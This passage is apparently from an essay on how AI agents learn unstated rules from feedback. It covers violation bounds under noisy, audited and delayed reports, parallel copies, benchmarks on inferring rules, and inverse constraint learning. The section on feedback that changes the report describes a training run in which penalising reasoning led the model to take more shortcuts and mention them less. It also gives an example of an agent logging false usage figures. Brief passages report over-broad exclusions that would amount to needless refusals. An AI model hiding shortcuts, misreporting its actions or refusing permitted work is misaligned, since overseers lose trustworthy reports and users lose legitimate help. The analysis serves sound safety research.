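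Missing reports do much less damage than noisy ones if the gaps are random. Suppose the operator audits a random tenth of the agent's actions, chosen after the agent has acted, and reports the rule exactly for those. The agent can multiply each audited breach and its gradient by ten and record zero for every other round. If it exceeds the limit by 0.2 every time, it records 2 in a tenth of the rounds, which averages 0.2. These records are unbiased estimates of the breach. A breach is never negative, so budget violation and hard violation are the same here, and Aggarwal's algorithm keeps expected hard violation to order √(T log T). For an operator with a limited budget, a few careful audits may be better than a cheap, unreliable check of everything. Complaints aren't a random sample, because they depend on who notices. If nobody complains about an overrun below 0.1, the agent will learn a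 limit that is 0.1 too high.

Convexity is a good assumption for quantities such as spending or request rates, but a poor one for discrete choices such as which file to delete. Theorists can handle discrete choices by letting the agent assign a probability to each option, but the guarantee then covers only the expected breach, so a 1% chance of deleting a customer's records counts as 0.01 of a breach.

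Rules with alternatives cause a similar problem. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test in which agents can probe a hidden rule before they make a decision, includes rules that require every input to reach its threshold and rules that require only one to do so. If there are two inputs, each with a threshold of 1, and only one has to reach it, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), fails, so the permitted set isn't convex. The proofs for gradient methods then don't apply, because they rely on a small step against the reported gradient bringing the learner closer to every always-feasible action.

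The same task often allows both reversible and irreversible breaches. An agent can revert a bad edit, but it can't recall a password it has published. A bound on total violation gives little assurance against irreversible breaches, since even a total of 1 can leave the agent with at most a 37% chance of avoiding disaster.

### A thousand copies and one late report

The theorems describe one learner that gets a report after each action. Companies can run many copies of the same agent at once, and the copies may all act before any of them gets a report.

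In the shared-resource example, a single agent that starts with a share of 1 and then takes the lowest limit reported so far has a hard violation of at most 1, however long it runs. Suppose 1,000 copies follow this strategy, each with its own share and the same limit of 0.5. They pool their reports, but all of them act before the first report arrives. Every copy takes 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.5, for a total violation of 500. One copy acting 1,000 times in a row would exceed the limit only once, by 0.5.

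The same happens with every later drop. If m_k is the lowest limit after k batches, each copy in the next batch breaches by at most m_k − m_{k+1}. Adding up the batches gives

hard violation ≤ 1,000 × (1 − final lowest limit),

so the bound of 1 becomes 1,000. With limits of 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 in four batches, a single copy would have a hard violation of 0.6, and the 1,000 copies have 600.

A single fast agent can be in the same position. If it acts every 3.6 seconds and each report takes an hour, about 1,000 of its actions are awaiting reports at any time. If the limit drops, the agent keeps breaching it until a report reveals the change.

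One remedy is to let one copy act first, as a pilot, and make the other 999 wait for its report. This brings the bound back to 1 if the limit stays the same for the whole batch, because only the pilot can breach it. If the limit can drop while the others are acting, the pilot's report may be out of date and the bound is 1,000 again.

Another remedy is to start small. If each copy takes 0.01 in the first batch, the batch can exceed its limits by at most 10 in total, and if the rule is fixed, no further breaches follow. This forgoes up to 990 in reward, but only once. Starting small doesn't protect against later drops in the limit, because by then the copies have moved up to the reported limit.

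Copies do help with noise. A thousand reports on the same limit, with independent errors, are together about 32 times as precise as one. (If all the reports come from the same faulty meter, the extra copies add nothing.)

### What delay does to the general bounds

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved a general result about regret with late reports. Their method runs several instances of an ordinary learning algorithm. When it is time to act, it uses an instance that isn't waiting for a report, and creates a new one if all of them are. With at most G reports outstanding, it needs G + 1 instances. If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most f(T), the combination has at most

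(G + 1) · f(T/(G + 1)).

For f(T) = √T this is √((G + 1)T). Over a million rounds with 999 reports outstanding, it is about 31,600 instead of 1,000.

When the delay is constant and each report reveals the whole loss function, no algorithm can do better in the worst case if the ordinary algorithm was already optimal. The adversary can repeat each loss 1,000 times, so a million rounds contain only 1,000 chances to learn. If the losses come from a fixed distribution, the delay only adds a term that depends on the number of outstanding reports, because old reports never go out of date.

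In later work on bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the outcome of its chosen action, delay adds a term to the regret bound instead of multiplying it. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the optimal regret under adversarial losses is of order √(KT) + √D for K actions, where D is the sum of all delays. With ten actions and the figures above, that is about 35,000, compared with 100,000 under the multiplicative bound.

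These results concern regret, but running separate instances also works for hard violation. Hard violation is a sum over rounds, so the total is the sum of the instances' violations. An action that obeys every rule also obeys the rules given to each instance. Running the 2024 algorithm of Sinha and Vaze this way gives hard violation of order √((G + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Abdullah and colleagues use one instance and let it forecast the reports it is still waiting for. With reports m rounds late and a fixed benchmark, their bound on hard violation is of order

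(m + 1)^(3/2) · √E · log T + (m + 1) · log T,

where E is the total squared error of the forecasts. With m = 999, a million rounds and bad forecasts, this exceeds the largest violation possible, so it guarantees nothing, and separate instances give a better rate. With perfect forecasts only the second term remains, about 14,000, ignoring constants. Their method also handles rules that depend on the last m actions, such as an hourly quota. An action's full effect on such a rule becomes clear only m rounds later, so the memory behaves like a delay.

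### Do agents infer the rule behind a correction?

An agent that receives a correction can record only that case or work out the rule behind it. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests which an agent does. The agent writes programs that count records, such as flight segments, under instructions like "segments in review queue B8 are not counted". It learns that Lufthansa belongs to B8, and feedback on its practice attempts then reveals that Thai Airways does too but ITA Airways doesn't. The hidden rule is that B8 contains the founding members of Star Alliance. The final test includes founding members that never appeared in the feedback, such as United Airlines.

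The benchmark has 80 hidden rules in 20 chains of four levels, and each level adds a rule to the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues tested six methods that let an agent update its own notes. One of them, ACE, edits an itemised playbook, and another, Dynamic Cheatsheet, rewrites a running summary after every attempt. The "hint" in the table is a fixed text explaining that each label stands for a well-known named group and how to use the evidence, but it names none of the groups.

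| Test accuracy | GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48% | 33% |
| Raw record of practice kept in the prompt | 52% | 70% |
| ACE | 53% | 78% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 53% | 79% |
| ACE with the hint | 67% | 81% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet with the hint | 68% | 84% |

(An agent that learns nothing still scores, because some test inputs contain only the examples given in the instructions.)

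With GPT-6-Luna, the agents mostly learned individual exceptions rather than the general rules. ACE applied the rule to the member revealed in practice 92.5% of the time, but to unseen members only 12% of the time. It passed 95% of the practice levels but only 8% of the test inputs that required an inferred rule. An operator who judged this agent by whether it repeated its mistakes would have thought it had learned the rules.

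A cautious agent might reasonably refuse to generalise from so little evidence, so Qiu and colleagues also ran a version in which another member appeared after the first attempt, showing that the list was incomplete. ACE added that member to its list but still caught the last unseen member only 9.5% of the time.

GPT-6-Sol, the stronger model, inferred most of the rules. With ACE, it caught 68% of the unseen cases that the rules covered, and with Dynamic Cheatsheet, it caught 76%. It left alone 90–95% of the cases that the rules didn't cover. That is a large improvement, but the model would still break a rule in about one of every three or four new cases that the rules cover.

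Some methods made the opposite error and excluded too much. ReasoningBank, which stores general strategies, led GPT-6-Sol to exclude almost anything that looked similar and keep only 21% of the non-members. In an agent that acts for people, these errors would be needless refusals.

The model already knows all the groups in this test. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) removes that advantage by using 20 invented text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five times, or ten for the five hardest, and may carry over what they have learned.

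Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the eleven models, averaging 61 out of 100 and improving by 23 points between the early and late attempts. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22 and improved by 9. The top human players had a higher peak than Claude Opus 5.5 (84 against 80) but a lower average (54). Li and colleagues selected these players by their peaks, so the peak comparison is biased in their favor. The best agents can therefore learn strange rules from feedback, but they need several attempts, and in deployment some of those attempts would breach safety constraints.

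In half of the games, the characters or the layout change between attempts while the rule stays the same. Agents can learn more slowly in these games, and weaker models tend to slow down more. Agents also drew overly broad conclusions. After a single failure in a game about combining ingredients, one agent wrote a note to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

In both studies, the way an agent stores its experience affected its results, but the effect differed between models. GPT-6-Luna generalised better from the raw record than from its own notes, while GPT-6-Sol did at least as well with notes. In the games, Kimi K3 did best with full records, while Claude Opus 5 had a higher average with a method that rewrites its own instructions.

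### Asking before acting

Neither study lets the agent ask about the rule. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether a model asks when it should. The model receives a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action, and chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. The theory of mentors doesn't distinguish between asking for permission and requesting information, but an operator would want that distinction. If an agent isn't allowed to delete any folder and asks only which one to delete, it will still break the rule once it gets an answer.

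This design measures judgement more than behaviour, because the model doesn't carry out the action and the prompt lists asking as an option. An agent in the middle of a task has to think of asking on its own. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) looks at behaviour more directly by testing whether agents stay within the scope of a user's instruction when no technical barrier enforces it and nobody is trying to mislead them.

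### Learning from other people's behaviour

An agent can also learn a rule without breaking it, by watching people who already know it. In *inverse constraint learning*, the agent knows roughly what these people want. If they repeatedly avoid an action that would help them get it, the agent infers that a rule forbids that action. For example, a courier who always drives around a square, even though crossing it would be shorter, probably isn't allowed to cross it.

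An agent that must never break a rule needs an initial set of safe actions, which it can infer from demonstrations. But it can only learn a rule from demonstrations where breaking that rule would have benefited the demonstrator. For example, if no courier had a reason to enter a yard, their routes are no evidence about whether it is off limits.

Agents can also learn from sanctions against others. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) studied "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Such rules can make a group more stable because they give its members frequent, low-stakes opportunities to see whether people still enforce rules. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster and colleagues, 2022) found that simulated foragers learned to avoid a berry with delayed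 harmful effects more easily when others punished them for eating it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the group's results further because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules.

In the theory, a sanction gives an agent feedback before the harm arrives, but its severity need not be proportional to the harm. An agent that judged the seriousness of a breach by the severity of its punishment would conclude that the harmless berry was dangerous if eating it were severely punished.

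### When feedback changes the report

All the bounds assume that the agent can't influence the accuracy of the reports. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this assumption failed. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant for the model's solutions but was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a run in which the model received a penalty that depended on its reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend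 on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less. The run was small and not part of any production model.

As a rough guide, assume that shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

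The resource example shows why the theorems don't apply in this case. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the operator relies on the agent's own log. If the agent takes 0.7 each round but logs 0.5, the recorded violation is 0, while the true violation is 0.2 per round, or 2,000 after 10,000 rounds. Averaging doesn't remove the error, because it is always in the same direction. If training can change how an agent writes its log, changing the log may be the easiest way for an algorithm to reduce the reported violation.

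Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An operator can apply the same principle to rules by basing penalties on measurements the agent can't influence, such as random audits, and attaching no consequences to the agent's own account, so that the account remains useful as evidence.

### How much the worst case matters

One reading of the theorems is that operators should tell agents the rules in advance, give them a safe default and let them ask questions. The case for this is strong, partly because some of the lower bounds, including Aggarwal's, hold even if the opponent doesn't react to the agent. An agent that doesn't know whether its share is subject to a cap or a minimum may commit a breach in round 1, and the operator could remove that risk by stating the rule in a sentence. Where a breach can't be undone, feedback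 comes too late, and the positive results all rely on a known safe action or on someone to ask.

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues support this reading for the weaker model. Feedback alone improved GPT-6-Luna's accuracy by at most 5 points. Also telling the agents that labels stand for well-known groups added a further 19 points for ACE and 13 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. Giving this information only at the first level still left both agents about 11 points ahead on average over all four levels, so one general remark about what the operator's rules are like can help more than many corrections.

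However, telling an agent the names of the groups isn't enough on its own. With the names but no feedback, GPT-6-Luna scored only 58% and wrongly excluded 42% of the non-members. With both names and feedback, ACE reached 74% and Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 76%. A rule stated in words leaves its boundary vague, and corrections help define it.

The other reading is that worst-case bounds say little about agents that already know a great deal about human rules. A bound that must hold for every conceivable rule is bound to be pessimistic for an agent that can guess which rules are likely. For a fixed rule, the halving algorithm puts a number on this if the agent gives likelier rules more weight and follows the weighted majority. When the true rule starts with a fraction w of the total weight, the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes:

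| Initial weight on the true rule | Mistakes, at most | With 1,000 copies acting before each report |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 9 | 9,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19 | 19,000 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

In the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, each example belongs to 6.5 other published groups on average. An agent that gave equal weight to eight candidate groups would make at most three mistakes, whereas an agent that only lists exceptions could make one mistake for every member of the group. GPT-6-Sol's results are consistent with the first approach, since it learned most of the rules from a handful of corrections and the hint added only 3 to 5.5 points.

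But prior knowledge helps only as much as it fits the operator's rules. Qiu and colleagues chose groups that the model knew, and no model can know a company's internal list of restricted customers. A strong prior can also mislead, as common sense does in the game about promotion. Without feedback, GPT-6-Sol scored 33%, worse than an agent that applied each rule only to its example, because it guessed at categories such as "airlines based in European countries" and excluded values that it should have counted.

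The second reading is therefore right about how many mistakes a capable agent will make under familiar, stable rules, and the rates for adversarial rules predict that number poorly. It is much less reliable about the first mistake. If 1,000 copies are each 99% sure that an action is allowed, and each faces a different rule, about ten of them will commit a breach. If they all face the same rule and share the same belief, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will commit it before the first report arrives. Better prior knowledge makes that event less likely but does not reduce the number of breaches if it happens. Trying the action with one copy first, asking whether it is allowed, or stating the rule beforehand can prevent most or all of them.
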